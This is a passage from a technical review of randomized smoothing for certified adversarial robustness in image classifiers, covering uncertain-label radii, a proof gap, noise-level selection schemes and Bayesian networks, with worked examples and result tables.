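The smoothed classifier g* returns the answer that f* gives most often under noise, treating "uncertain" as one more label. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' rejector is a special case of such a score, but their smoothed classifier cannot return "uncertain".

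Let p_A now be the share of noisy copies that f* confidently labels A, p_v the share it calls uncertain, and p_B the largest share of any other confident label. If A is the most frequent answer at x, an attacker could make g* switch either to another confident label or to "uncertain". Däubener and colleagues define one radius for each view of what counts as a failure.

The first radius, R_CC, stands for "consistent and confident". Within it, g* keeps returning A. Cohen's theorem applies directly, with "uncertain" as a possible runner-up:

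R_CC = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(max(p_B, p_v))).

The second, R_NCL, stands for "no confident label change". Within it, g* is supposed to return either A or "uncertain", so the formula adds their shares together:

R_NCL = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A + p_v) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R_NCL is never smaller than R_CC, and it suits uses in which a confident error is far worse than no answer, such as reading a stop sign from a moving car. But R_NCL does not penalize rejections, so an attacker who only wants to disable the system can do so by forcing rejections within that radius. Only R_CC protects against this. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) takes a middle position. It penalizes each rejection by an amount that never increases with the size of the perturbation, so rejecting a barely altered image can count as a serious failure and rejecting a heavily altered one as a minor failure.

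How the radii compare with the ordinary R depends on which label loses votes to "uncertain". In the example below, σ is 0.25 and other labels always get the remaining 5% of the votes.

| | A | B | Uncertain | R_CC | R_NCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertain label | 0.60 | 0.35 | – | 0.080 (= R) | 0.080 (= R) |
| Votes taken mostly from B | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.121 | 0.190 |
| Votes taken equally from A and B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.190 |

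In the second row, B loses three times as many votes as A, and R_CC is 50% larger than R. In the third row, A and B lose the same number of votes, "uncertain" becomes the runner-up, and R_CC falls below R. R_NCL is the same in both rows because A and "uncertain" together have 75% of the votes and B has 20%.

The radius of 0.121 applies only to the smoothed classifier with the uncertain label. The original smoothed classifier may still change its answer just beyond 0.080. Däubener and colleagues conclude that the best uncertainty score is asymmetric near the boundary between A and B, high on B's side and low on A's.

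### A gap in the proof of R_NCL

R_CC follows from Cohen's theorem, but R_NCL does not. Däubener and colleagues prove it by repeating Cohen's argument with A's share replaced by the combined share of A and "uncertain". This shows that the combined share stays larger than B's share at every point within R_NCL. However, g* compares each answer's share separately, so it can still return B. For example, if the shares at some nearby point are 0.31 for A, 0.24 for "uncertain" and 0.45 for B, the combined share of 0.55 is larger than B's, but g* returns B.

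This could be a harmless flaw if such a point never occurred within the radius. It can occur, as an example shows. (The example and the repair that follows are an independent check and do not come from the paper.)

Suppose σ = 0.25 and, at an input x, A has 45% of the votes, "uncertain" 35% and B 20%. R_NCL is then 0.210. The base classifier returns B wherever the noisy copy lies more than 0.210 from x in one particular direction, which happens for 20% of copies. For all other copies, the position along a second, perpendicular direction decides between A and "uncertain". As x moves towards B's region, B's share grows and the other two shrink by the same factor, because the move does not affect the second direction.

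| Distance moved | A | Uncertain | B | Answer of g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.33 | A |
| 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.40 | B |
| 0.179 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.45 | B |

B becomes the most frequent answer at a distance of about 0.121, well inside the supposed radius of 0.210. The two earlier examples fail in the same way. R_NCL is 0.190 in both, but with a base classifier of this kind, g* returns B from a distance of about 0.144 when the uncertain votes come mostly from B, and from about 0.115 when they come equally from both classes.

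The failure can also occur with a natural uncertainty score. If the score is smooth, a strip of uncertain inputs may have to separate those confidently classified as A from those confidently classified as B, but the strip can be arbitrarily thin and need not change the result.

Changing the decision rule restores the guarantee. Under the new rule, g* returns a confident label only if that label has more than half of the votes, and otherwise returns "uncertain". Within R_NCL, the combined share of A and "uncertain" exceeds B's share. These two shares add up to at most 1, so B has less than half of the votes and g* cannot return it. In the table, the last two answers become "uncertain", as does the second.

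Certified segmentation already uses a rule of this kind. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer et al., 2021) uses smoothing to label an image pixel by pixel. According to *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the method labels a pixel only if the probability of its top label exceeds a threshold of at least one half.

Under the majority rule, g* rejects even the unperturbed input in the example with A at 45%. When A has 55%, g* still returns A, but the radius within which it is certain to keep doing so shrinks from 0.121 to σΦ⁻¹(0.55) = 0.031. But the radius without a confident change grows slightly, from R_NCL = 0.190 to σΦ⁻¹(1 − p_B) = 0.210, because B stays below one half up to that distance.

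A fairer baseline is a smoothed classifier that has no uncertainty score but follows the same majority rule, refusing to answer when no label has more than half of the votes. With A at 60% and B at 35%, it makes no confident change within 0.096. The increase from 0.080 to 0.096 therefore comes only from accepting refusals as safe. The remaining increase, from 0.096 to 0.210, comes from the uncertainty score, which reduced B's share from 35% to 20%.

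The published values of R_NCL remain valid under the majority rule for every input on which the confident label has a majority. Däubener and colleagues found that certifying labels without a majority added little for ordinary smoothed classifiers, which suggests that inputs with no majority label are rare. They would be somewhat more common once some votes go to "uncertain".

### What a useless score and a perfect score would do

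R_NCL can grow even if the uncertainty score carries no information. Every flagged copy counts toward A's side of the comparison, including those that had voted for B, so flagging more copies never lowers R_NCL as long as A stays the most frequent answer. Däubener and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which the base classifier calls everything uncertain. R_NCL is then as large as possible, but the classifier is useless.

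The next table adds two scores to the example, one that flags copies at random and one that flags exactly the copies that do not vote for A. The last column gives the radius when the smoothed classifier ignores flagged votes, as Sheikholeslami and colleagues' classifier does. We calculate this radius with B's actual share instead of their upper bound. The radii in the last row assume 100,000 samples.

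| Copies flagged | A | B | Uncertain | R_CC | R_NCL | Flagged votes ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 20%, at random | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.067 |
| 20%, mostly from B | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.121 | 0.190 | 0.121 |
| All votes against A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.063 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The random score raises R_NCL by more than 60%, so a larger R_NCL is not by itself evidence of good uncertainty estimation. (Under the majority rule, this score would pay for its errors, because A has only 48% and g* would reject the input.)

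Flagging inputs as uncertain at random can never raise R_CC, because removing the same fraction of both shares always narrows the gap between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B). "Uncertain" may also become the new runner-up. An R_CC above R therefore shows that the score flagged votes for A's rivals at a higher rate than votes for A.

The reverse does not hold, because the perfect score gives a smaller R_CC than no score. It moves every opposing vote to "uncertain", which then has 40% of the votes, whereas B had 35% without a score. R_CC is largest when the opposing votes are split between B and "uncertain", so a mediocre score can give a larger R_CC than a perfect one.

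Of the three radii, only the one that ignores flagged votes falls when the score is useless and rises steadily as the score improves. Like Cohen's R, it certifies that the label does not change. Däubener and colleagues did not measure this radius.

### Measured radii

Däubener and colleagues used Cohen and colleagues' classifiers, two sets of SmoothAdv classifiers and two new combinations, without retraining any networks. SmoothCCAT puts the diffusion denoiser of Carlini and colleagues in front of a network from Stutz and colleagues, and SmoothViT puts a diffusion denoiser in front of a vision transformer. For each classifier, they tried three uncertainty scores: the entropy, the highest softmax probability ("confidence") and the margin. They set each threshold so that clean accuracy on separate validation images fell by at most 1%.

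They also changed the sampling, using a pilot sample of 1,000 noisy copies instead of 100 to identify the runner-up as well as the winner. If this succeeds, they bound the two shares separately instead of using Cohen's shortcut. The change raised certified accuracy slightly even without rejection, and they sensibly calculated the baseline R in the same way. Their stated error rate of 0.001 looks a little too low, because the pilot can pick the wrong runner-up with probability 0.001 and the later bounds can fail with the same probability, so the total could be as high as 0.002.

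The table shows the average change relative to R, in per cent, over correctly classified images.

| Data | Base classifier | σ | Entropy: R_CC | R_NCL | Confidence: R_CC | R_NCL | Margin: R_CC | R_NCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cohen | 0.25 | −2.7 | +3.9 | −3.8 | +6.7 | −9.0 | +14.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 0.25 | −2.4 | +2.2 | −3.9 | +4.6 | −7.4 | +10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothCCAT | 0.25 | −10.8 | +6.4 | −9.7 | +8.1 | −14.4 | +15.5 |
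| CIFAR-10 | SmoothCCAT | 0.3 | −8.6 | +13.7 | −9.8 | +17.3 | −11.75 | +20.93 |
| ImageNet | Cohen | 0.25 | −1.2 | +1.0 | −1.1 | +1.6 | −5.0 | +9.2 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | 0.25 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −1.4 | +1.0 | −4.3 | +6.8 |
| ImageNet | Cohen | 0.5 | +0.5 | +1.6 | −0.6 | +2.2 | −3.7 | +9.6 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | 0.5 | −1.7 | +0.8 | −1.3 | +0.9 | −4.7 | +7.1 |
| ImageNet | SmoothViT | 0.5 | −1.3 | +3.0 | −2.4 | +6.1 | −1.4 | +13.2 |

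The paper's abstract gives the largest increase, 20.93%, which is in R_NCL, the weaker guarantee. In the same setting, the radius within which the classifier keeps its confident label shrank by 11.75%. R_CC grew on average in only one of the 27 combinations, by half a per cent.

Averages of relative changes also give a lot of weight to images with very small radii. In the earlier example, R_NCL was 138% larger than R, but the difference was only 0.11. Certified accuracy is less sensitive to such cases. With entropy as the score, the share of images certified at radii between 0.2 and 0.8 was at most 1.7 percentage points higher for R_NCL than for R, and at radius 0.2 it was sometimes lower. The following CIFAR-10 percentages are for radius 0.4 and σ = 0.25.

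| Base classifier | R_CC | R | R_NCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 47.9 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| SmoothAdv | 58.9 | 60.2 | 60.9 |
| SmoothCCAT | 44.1 | 47.8 | 48.8 |

The choice of training matters far more here than the uncertain label. SmoothCCAT contains a network trained to lose confidence away from its training images, and it had the largest relative gains in R_NCL. But even with the uncertain label, the share of images it certified was about eleven percentage points lower than SmoothAdv's without rejection. It also lost the most from the requirement to stay confident. At radius 0.8, its certified accuracy fell from 23.7% for R to 14.0% for R_CC, presumably because noise moves images into the region where the network was trained to have low confidence.

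For individual images, the score seldom removed votes mainly from the intended labels. With entropy as the score, R_CC was larger than R for 0.6% to 8.2% of correctly classified images, depending on the network. SmoothCCAT at σ = 0.3 had the highest share, but R_CC was smaller than R for 87% of its images. For the ImageNet networks, the two radii were equal for 69% to 95% of images because almost no noisy copies were uncertain enough to be flagged.

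Some of the increases may also come from the sampling procedure. Suppose the votes against A are split among so many labels that the pilot identifies no runner-up and R relies on the pessimistic shortcut. If the uncertain label then collects enough of those votes to become a clear runner-up, the procedure bounds its share directly and certifies a larger radius because the estimate is better, even if the network is no more robust.

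### Why the margin stands out

The margin gave the largest R_NCL for every network, and Däubener and colleagues recommend it where the main danger is a confident error. The thresholds suggest why. For Cohen's CIFAR-10 network, a copy counted as uncertain if its entropy was at least 1.545, its highest probability at most 0.39, or its margin at most 0.109, depending on the score used. If the network gives two labels a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is only 0.69 and the highest probability is 0.5, so the copy counts as uncertain only under the margin, which is 0.

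Copies of this kind lie on the boundary between two labels, where a smoothed classifier's votes switch from one to the other. With these thresholds, entropy and confidence register uncertainty only when the probability is spread over several labels. On ImageNet the entropy thresholds were between 3.9 and 4.7, so a copy with equal probabilities for forty labels still counted as confident. This may explain the tiny effects on ImageNet better than Däubener and colleagues' suggestion that the same noise harms larger images less.

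The comparison does not show that the margin is a better uncertainty score in general, because the three thresholds may flag different numbers of copies even though they reduce accuracy by about the same amount. Flagging more copies automatically raises R_NCL, and the larger losses in R_CC suggest that the margin did flag more. The exception is SmoothViT, where using the margin raised R_NCL by 13.2% and lowered R_CC by only 1.4%, a smaller loss than with confidence. This is the best sign in the data that a score can remove votes mainly from the wrong labels.

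Däubener and colleagues also tried thresholds that lowered accuracy on SmoothAdv by 0.5%, 2% or 5%. Looser thresholds brought both radii closer to R, and the differences between the three scores remained.

### Unfamiliar inputs

An uncertain label could also be useful without an attack, if g* returned it for out-of-distribution inputs. To test this, Däubener and colleagues used 200 CIFAR-100 images of telephones and keyboards, which are not among the ten CIFAR-10 labels. With Cohen's network and the margin, g* labeled these images uncertain more often than CIFAR-10 images, and "uncertain" was more often the runner-up. They describe this as a free gain in robustness.

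The evidence is thin. Däubener and colleagues chose these two classes because they differ clearly from the CIFAR-10 labels, and did not compare g* with an ordinary detector, such as a threshold on the average margin over the noisy copies. On ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar pictures known to be difficult, familiar and unfamiliar images gave almost the same results for every network except SmoothViT. The researchers suspect that the noise destroys the small details that make these pictures unusual.

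They also give no radius for inputs that g* marks as uncertain, though Cohen's theorem would provide one. If most noisy copies of an input are uncertain, the usual formula gives a distance within which an attacker cannot make g* return a confident label. Kopetzki and colleagues certified their detectors in essentially this way.

### Better uncertainty scores

All three scores in these experiments come from the softmax output of a single network. The framework would also accept scores from Monte Carlo dropout or stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian. Däubener and colleagues mention both methods but tested neither. No later study seems to have varied the quality of the score.

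Such a study would have to keep the base classifier's labels fixed, since an ensemble that also changed the votes would mix two effects. It would also have to flag the same share of noisy copies with each score and include random flagging as a baseline. Computation is an obstacle because certification already runs the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and an uncertainty score that needs ten passes per copy would raise this to a million passes. Single-pass methods such as SNGP would avoid most of the added computation, but they require a network trained for the purpose.

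## Choosing a model or a noise level by uncertainty

A system can pass an uncertain input to a different network, or smooth it with a different noise level, instead of refusing it. This is useful because no single noise level suits every input. Suppose the correct label for a picture of a ship gets 99.9% of the votes at σ = 0.25 and 90% at σ = 1.0. The certified radius is then 0.77 at the lower level and 1.28 at the higher one. For a picture of a cat, the correct label gets 90% at σ = 0.25 but only 30% at σ = 1.0, so the certified radius is 0.32 at the lower level, and the higher level gives no certificate. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, measured the noise level at which the correct label loses its majority on CIFAR-10 training images. It was much higher for ships than for other classes, possibly because of the sea in the background.

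Accuracy and robustness also tend to come from different networks. On ImageNet, an ordinary EfficientNet-B7 labels 83.4% of test images correctly, while a smoothed ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 labels 57.2% correctly but can certify many of its answers. A system could use uncertainty to choose the network or noise level for each input. But that choice would need its own certificate, because an attacker could target it, for example by making a robustly classified image look uncertain so that the system sends it to the unprotected network.

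### Why the noise level cannot vary freely

Cohen's theorem compares the votes at x with the votes at a nearby point, using the same noise at both. If σ depends on the input, the nearby point may get a different noise level, in which case we can infer almost nothing about its votes from the votes at x.

In high dimensions, even a small difference in σ can change the predicted label. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35. At σ = 0.475 the length is about 26.3, so the two ranges of lengths hardly overlap. Suppose a base classifier returns A on noisy copies more than 27.0 away from x and B on closer ones. A gets about 98% of the votes at σ = 0.5, which would give a certified radius of about 1.0, but only about 2% at σ = 0.475. If σ drops by 5% right next to x, a tiny change to the input is therefore enough to change the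 label from A to B.

According to Sun and colleagues, Súkeník and colleagues showed in 2022 that proofs built on this kind of worst case allow σ to vary very little. Súkeník and colleagues proposed a scheme that is valid because σ changes slowly enough, but they reported little benefit from it. Others, such as Alfarra and colleagues, stored a region around each test input and kept σ fixed inside it, so the answer for one input depends on which inputs came before it.

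### Handing uncertain inputs to a more accurate network

*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by keeping σ fixed and choosing between two networks. Its design, ACES, combines a smoothed network with an accurate "core" network that gets no noise and has no certificate. ACES adapts a 2021 architecture by Müller and colleagues that used deterministic certification instead of smoothing.

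The uncertainty signal is the entropy of the smoothed network's softmax output, rescaled between 0 and 1. Each noisy copy votes for the smoothed network if its entropy is at most a threshold θ, and for the core network otherwise. This rule resembles Däubener and colleagues' uncertain label, except that an uncertain input still gets an answer.

Because the choice is itself a majority vote under noise, Cohen's theorem certifies it. Let p_S be the share of copies that vote for the smoothed network, and p_A the share on which that network returns its winning label. If the smoothed network answers, the combined radius is

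R = min(σΦ⁻¹(p_S), σΦ⁻¹(p_A)).

No perturbation smaller than R can change the choice of network or the label. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.95 and p_S = 0.80, the radius is 0.82 for the label and 0.42 for the choice, so R is the smaller value, 0.42. If the core network supplies the label, R is 0. Each of the two lower bounds uses half of the permitted error rate α. If the samples do not determine which network to use, ACES returns a label only when both networks predict it.

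The table gives results for 500 ImageNet images, with an EfficientNet-B7 as the core network and a consistency-trained ResNet-50 smoothed at σ = 0.5. All figures are percentages.

| Threshold θ | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (smoothed network only) | 57.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 34.6 |
| 0.3 | 68.8 | 44.4 | 39.2 | 32.8 |
| 0.2 | 75.4 | 41.2 | 35.8 | 30.0 |
| 0.1 | 80.0 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
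| 0 (core network only) | 83.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combined radius never exceeds the smoothed network's own, so ACES cannot certify any image that this network could not certify alone. It improves clean accuracy, but the additional images it classifies correctly have no protection. At θ = 0.3, ACES gains 11.6 points of clean accuracy and loses 3.0 points of certified accuracy at radius 1.0, which is a good exchange for anyone who expects few attacks.

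At θ = 0.1, ACES sent 45% of the images to the smoothed network and reached a clean accuracy of 80.0% and a certified accuracy of 28.2% at radius 1.0. Sending a random 45% there would give about 72% and 19%, even if no attacker could influence the choice, so using entropy added eight or nine points on each measure. Horváth and colleagues also trained a separate network to make the choice. Such a network had worked much better than entropy in the 2021 architecture, but entropy worked better under smoothing.

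The paper claims in its headline comparison that ACES has 15.8 points more clean accuracy than a single smoothed network at the same average certified radius (ACR), but the full table is less favorable to ACES. For example, the single network at σ = 0.5 and ACES with σ = 1.0 and θ = 0.4 both have an ACR of 0.800. ACES has a clean accuracy of 72.8%, against 57.2% for the single network, but it certifies only 31.0% of images at radius 0.5, against 48.8%. The ACRs are equal because ACES also certifies some images at radii of 2 and above, which the single network cannot do.

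### Passing the input to a lower noise level

Jeong and Shin use a cascade that chooses among several noise levels based on confidence. It starts with the highest level and returns a label if that label wins more than half of the votes. Otherwise it tries the next lower level, and it abstains if no level produces a majority. All levels use the same diffusion denoiser and classifier.

The signal is the top-class probability itself. Suppose the cascade stops at level σ_k with label A. An attacker can change the answer either by taking away A's majority at σ_k or by giving another label a majority at a higher level, which answers first. The combined radius is therefore the smaller of

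σ_k Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the minimum of σ_j Φ⁻¹(1 − p_{j,B}) over all higher levels σ_j and all labels B other than A,

where p_{j,B} is B's share of the votes at σ_j. (A majority for A at a higher level does no harm, because the answer stays the same.) Suppose A wins 90% at σ = 0.5, after no label had a majority at σ = 1.0. If the strongest rival had 20% at σ = 1.0, the combined radius is 0.64, the same as for σ = 0.5 alone. If it had 45%, a shift of 0.13 might give it a majority, and the combined radius falls to 0.13.

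The following table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 samples per level. Rows marked "Tuned" use a denoiser that Jeong and Shin fine-tuned for smoothing.

| Noise levels | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89.5 | 59.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75.3 | 50.6 | 31.0 | 14.3 |
| 1.0 | 48.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | 11.8 |
| Cascade of all three | 80.5 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 11.8 |
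| 0.5, tuned | 75.1 | 53.3 | 32.5 | 15.3 |
| 1.0, tuned | 52.6 | 36.7 | 24.9 | 16.1 |
| Cascade of 0.25 and 0.5, tuned | 85.1 | 53.3 | 32.9 | 14.9 |
| Cascade of all three, tuned | 79.6 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 |

The cascade is built to keep every answer that its highest level would give alone. As expected, it matches that level at large radii, and it improves on it at small radii. The two-level cascade performs best. It scores ten points higher than the tuned classifier with σ = 0.5 at radius 0 and loses almost nothing at other radii.

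The cascade of three noise levels does much worse than σ = 0.5 alone at radii 0.5 and 1.0. The highest level returns a prediction whenever it has a bare majority, even when a lower level would certify a larger radius. An image with 55% of the votes at σ = 1.0 gets a radius of 0.13, although it might have 95% at σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.82. Raising the threshold does not solve this, since the attacker then only has to push the vote below the higher threshold. Raising it from 50% to 60% increased accuracy at radius 0 from 81.1% to 83.9% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.7% to 16.9%.

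The paper's headline result on ImageNet is a rise in clean accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5% and in certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%, compared with σ = 1.0 alone. The cascade accounts for 38 of the 42 points gained in clean accuracy, and the tuned denoiser for the rest. The rise at radius 2.0 is less convincing. With 10,000 samples, σ = 1.0 is the only noise level that can certify that radius, and it comes first in the cascade, so the cascade cannot improve on it there. Yet the untuned cascade scored 14.6%, two points above σ = 1.0 alone, so differences of this size must have some other cause, such as sampling.

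### Confident mistakes in the cascade

The cascade can correct a mistake only if the prediction at the higher noise level is uncertain. Jeong and Shin call a wrong answer without a majority "over-smoothing" and a wrong answer with a majority "over-confidence". At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, a single smoothed classifier failed on 43.8% of images through over-smoothing and on 7.6% through over-confidence. The cascade reduced over-smoothing errors to 5.0% but increased over-confident errors to 14.5%, because a confident error can occur at each additional noise level.

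Good uncertainty estimates should help here, and two results suggest that they do. In the first, which used separately trained networks, a network with plain noise-augmented training and one with consistency training had almost the same accuracy at σ = 1.0 (42.2% and 43.1%), but their cascades reached 70.7% and 57.6%. Jeong and Shin blame the lack of a shared denoiser, but both cascades lack one, so the gap between them probably reflects the consistency penalty, which favors stable predictions whether or not they are right.

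The other result comes from fine-tuning the denoiser with two extra loss terms. When two noisy copies of an image get the same wrong label, an "anti-consistency" term pushes their predictions apart. A Brier term pulls predictions towards the true label, except where the classifier is confidently wrong. The table shows the effect of these terms on the three-level cascade, in per cent except for the ACR.

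| Fine-tuning | Over-confident errors | r = 0 | r = 1.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 80.5 | 21.7 | 0.579 |
| Anti-consistency only | 11.4 | 83.9 | 19.8 | 0.566 |
| Both terms | 16.8 | 79.6 | 25.0 | 0.645 |

Reducing confident errors made the cascade more accurate but did not enlarge its certified radii. The radii grew when the Brier term was added, which, like other robust training, raises the vote for the correct label. The complete method made more over-confident errors than the cascade without fine-tuning, although Jeong and Shin present it as a remedy for over-confidence.

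### A certified choice of noise level

*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which Sun and colleagues published in December 2025, has a separate network choose the noise level. This network, the variance estimator, picks one of a few candidates, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. It is smoothed too, with a fixed noise level σ_e that is at least as high as every candidate. If it picks the winning candidate σ_c on a share q of noisy copies, the choice cannot change within

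R_σ = σ_e Φ⁻¹(q).

Inside that distance σ is constant, so the second stage is an ordinary smoothed classifier with noise level σ_c and radius R_c = σ_c Φ⁻¹(p_A). The combined radius is

R = min(R_σ, R_c).

The values of σ further away do not matter, so the earlier impossibility result does not apply to this design. Splitting α between the two stages barely reduces the radius, which fell from 2.2900 to 2.2877 in one example with 100,000 samples. A smoothed selector of this kind could also make it safe to choose a temperature for each input, as Delattre and colleagues do.

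An unstable choice reduces the combined radius far more. Suppose σ_c = 0.5 and p_A = 0.95, so R_c = 0.82. If σ_e = 1.0 and the estimator picks 0.5 on only 60% of noisy copies, R_σ and the combined radius are both 0.25. The combined radius stays at 0.82 only if the estimator picks 0.5 on at least 79% of copies.

Sun and colleagues train the estimator on certified radii rather than an uncertainty score. For each training image, they estimate the certified radius at every candidate noise level and use the softmax of these radii as the target probabilities. Radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 give targets of 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, while radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give nearly equal targets, because a wrong choice would reduce the radius only slightly. A consistency penalty makes the choice more stable under noise.

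They compare this design on ImageNet with an off-the-shelf classifier at single noise levels and with Jeong and Shin's cascade. The results are in per cent.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual, off-the-shelf | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
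| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |

Sun and colleagues stress the dual system's 7-point lead over the cascade at radius 1.0, but that comparison mixes the selection rule with two different kinds of fine-tuning. Up to radius 1.5, a single level of σ = 0.5 without any fine-tuning beats even the fine-tuned dual system, and at radius 2.0 a single level of σ = 1.0 beats it by 7 points. The dual system's advantage is that one classifier covers the whole range, which no single level does. Someone who cares about one particular radius would do better to choose σ for that radius in advance.

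Imperfect choices of noise level lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. A perfect choice that no attacker could influence would give every image its largest radius, so it would certify at least as many images at each radius as the best single level. The off-the-shelf dual system fell short of the best single level by 16 points at radius 0.5 (41.3% against 57.0%) and by 9 points at radius 1.0 (19.9% against 28.6%). With only 0.25 and 0.5 as candidates, it certified 48.4% and 25.9% at those radii, and its accuracy at radius 0 was 78.4%, five points above σ = 0.5 alone. Adding 0.75 to the original three candidates reduced certified accuracy at every radius.

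A more accurate estimator would not necessarily close the gap. The estimator picked the best level more often when trained on hard targets, which mark only that level, than on soft targets, but soft targets gave higher certified accuracy at almost every radius. The consistency penalty also made the choice less accurate, yet it improved results at large radii because R_σ limited fewer images. Computing the training radii from 10,000 samples instead of 100 made hardly any difference, and neither did replacing the ResNet-110 estimator with a ResNet-20.

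## Bayesian and stochastic networks under smoothing

The networks in the earlier sections mostly return the same label for the same noisy copy of an input. A Bayesian neural network may return different labels, because it has a posterior distribution over weights instead of one fixed setting. Each prediction can use a new sample of weights, so the base classifier is random even before smoothing adds noise to the input.

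### Random weights and noisy inputs

Write f_w for the network with weights w. For a noisy copy z, let q_A(z) be the posterior probability that the weights take a value for which f_w(z) = A. The top-class probability now covers both kinds of randomness:

p_A = P(f_w(x + ε) = A) = E[q_A(x + ε)].

Since q_A lies between 0 and 1, the general result of Levine et al. and Salman et al. applies, and the certified radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

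Input noise limits how fast the class probabilities can change as x moves, but randomness in the weights does not. Suppose a Bayesian network without input noise returns class A for 99% of its weight settings at x. All of those settings could return class B at a point right next to x, so the 99% agreement gives no certified radius. Under smoothing, the spread of the weights affects the certificate only through p_A, the probability that the network returns A over both the input noise and the weights.

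Disagreement between weight settings shrinks the certified radius R when each noisy copy is classified with a single draw of weights, but much less when each is classified by a majority vote among many draws. Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that 70% of the weight settings predict A on every noisy copy. With one fresh draw of weights per copy, p_A is 0.70 and R is 0.26. With a majority vote among eleven fresh draws per copy, p_A rises to 0.92 and R to 0.71, at eleven times the computation. Averaging over the whole posterior would give A on every copy, so only the number of noisy copies would limit R.

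The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes independent samples, so each noisy copy of the input needs its own draw of weights. If the certifier draws the weights once and reuses them for all 100,000 copies, the certificate is valid only for the network with those weights.

### Smoothing as inference about a clean input

The posterior over weights expresses uncertainty about the model. One can read the input noise as uncertainty too, about what the input was before an attacker altered it. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, describe the attacker as a random channel that turns a clean input x into the observed input x′. The defender reasons backwards from x′ to the clean inputs that could have produced it, and averages the network's predictions over those inputs and over the weights:

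p(y | x′, D) = E over w given D of ( E over x given x′ and w of p(y | x, w) ).

They prove that this formula becomes randomized smoothing under three assumptions: the posterior puts all its probability on a single setting of the weights, every clean input is equally likely beforehand, and the attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The possible clean inputs then follow a Gaussian distribution centered on x′, and the formula averages the softmax scores over that distribution, as soft smoothing does, rather than counting votes.

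This reading explains where the noise could come from, but it does not produce the certificate. The Bayesian model assumes an attacker who adds noise at random, while Cohen's theorem covers one who chooses the perturbation deliberately. A more realistic prior can even invalidate the certificate. In their experiments, Arce and colleagues replace the flat prior with the training set, so the clean input must be one of the training images. As an independent check, take σ = 0.5 and two training images with different labels, 10 apart. Moving x′ by 0.1 in the direction from the first to the second changes the odds between them by a factor of e⁴ ≈ 55, which can lower the first label's probability from 0.88 to 0.12. The smoothing formula would give a radius of 0.59 for a score of 0.88. Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoiser also relies on knowledge of natural images, but their method first adds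 noise to the image it receives, so the theorem still applies.

The experiments measured accuracy under attack, without certificates. On MNIST, an attack of l2 size 2 reduced an undefended Bayesian network's accuracy from 96% to 6%. The two versions of the backward-reasoning defence kept accuracy at 77% and 81%, but reached only 87% and 89% on clean images. Their probabilities on clean images were also poor, with an average negative log-likelihood of 10.2 for one version and 3.5 for the other, compared with 0.12 for the undefended network. Arce and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to oversmoothing. Evidently, a defence derived from Bayesian principles can still give badly calibrated probabilities when its approximations are crude.

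### Certifying a Bayesian network without smoothing

One can also certify a Bayesian network by calculating directly with its weights. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish two properties. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability of drawing a network that gives a safe output for every input in a given region. Decision robustness means that the prediction averaged over the posterior is safe throughout the region. A Bayesian network can have decision robustness even if 40% of the networks drawn from the posterior fail somewhere in the region, because the averaged prediction may still keep its label.

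The method draws weight settings from the posterior and surrounds each with a small box of similar settings. It passes each box and the whole input region through the network layer by layer, keeping a lower and an upper limit on every intermediate value. If the final limits are safe, every network in the box is safe. Adding up the posterior probabilities of the safe, non-overlapping boxes gives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness.

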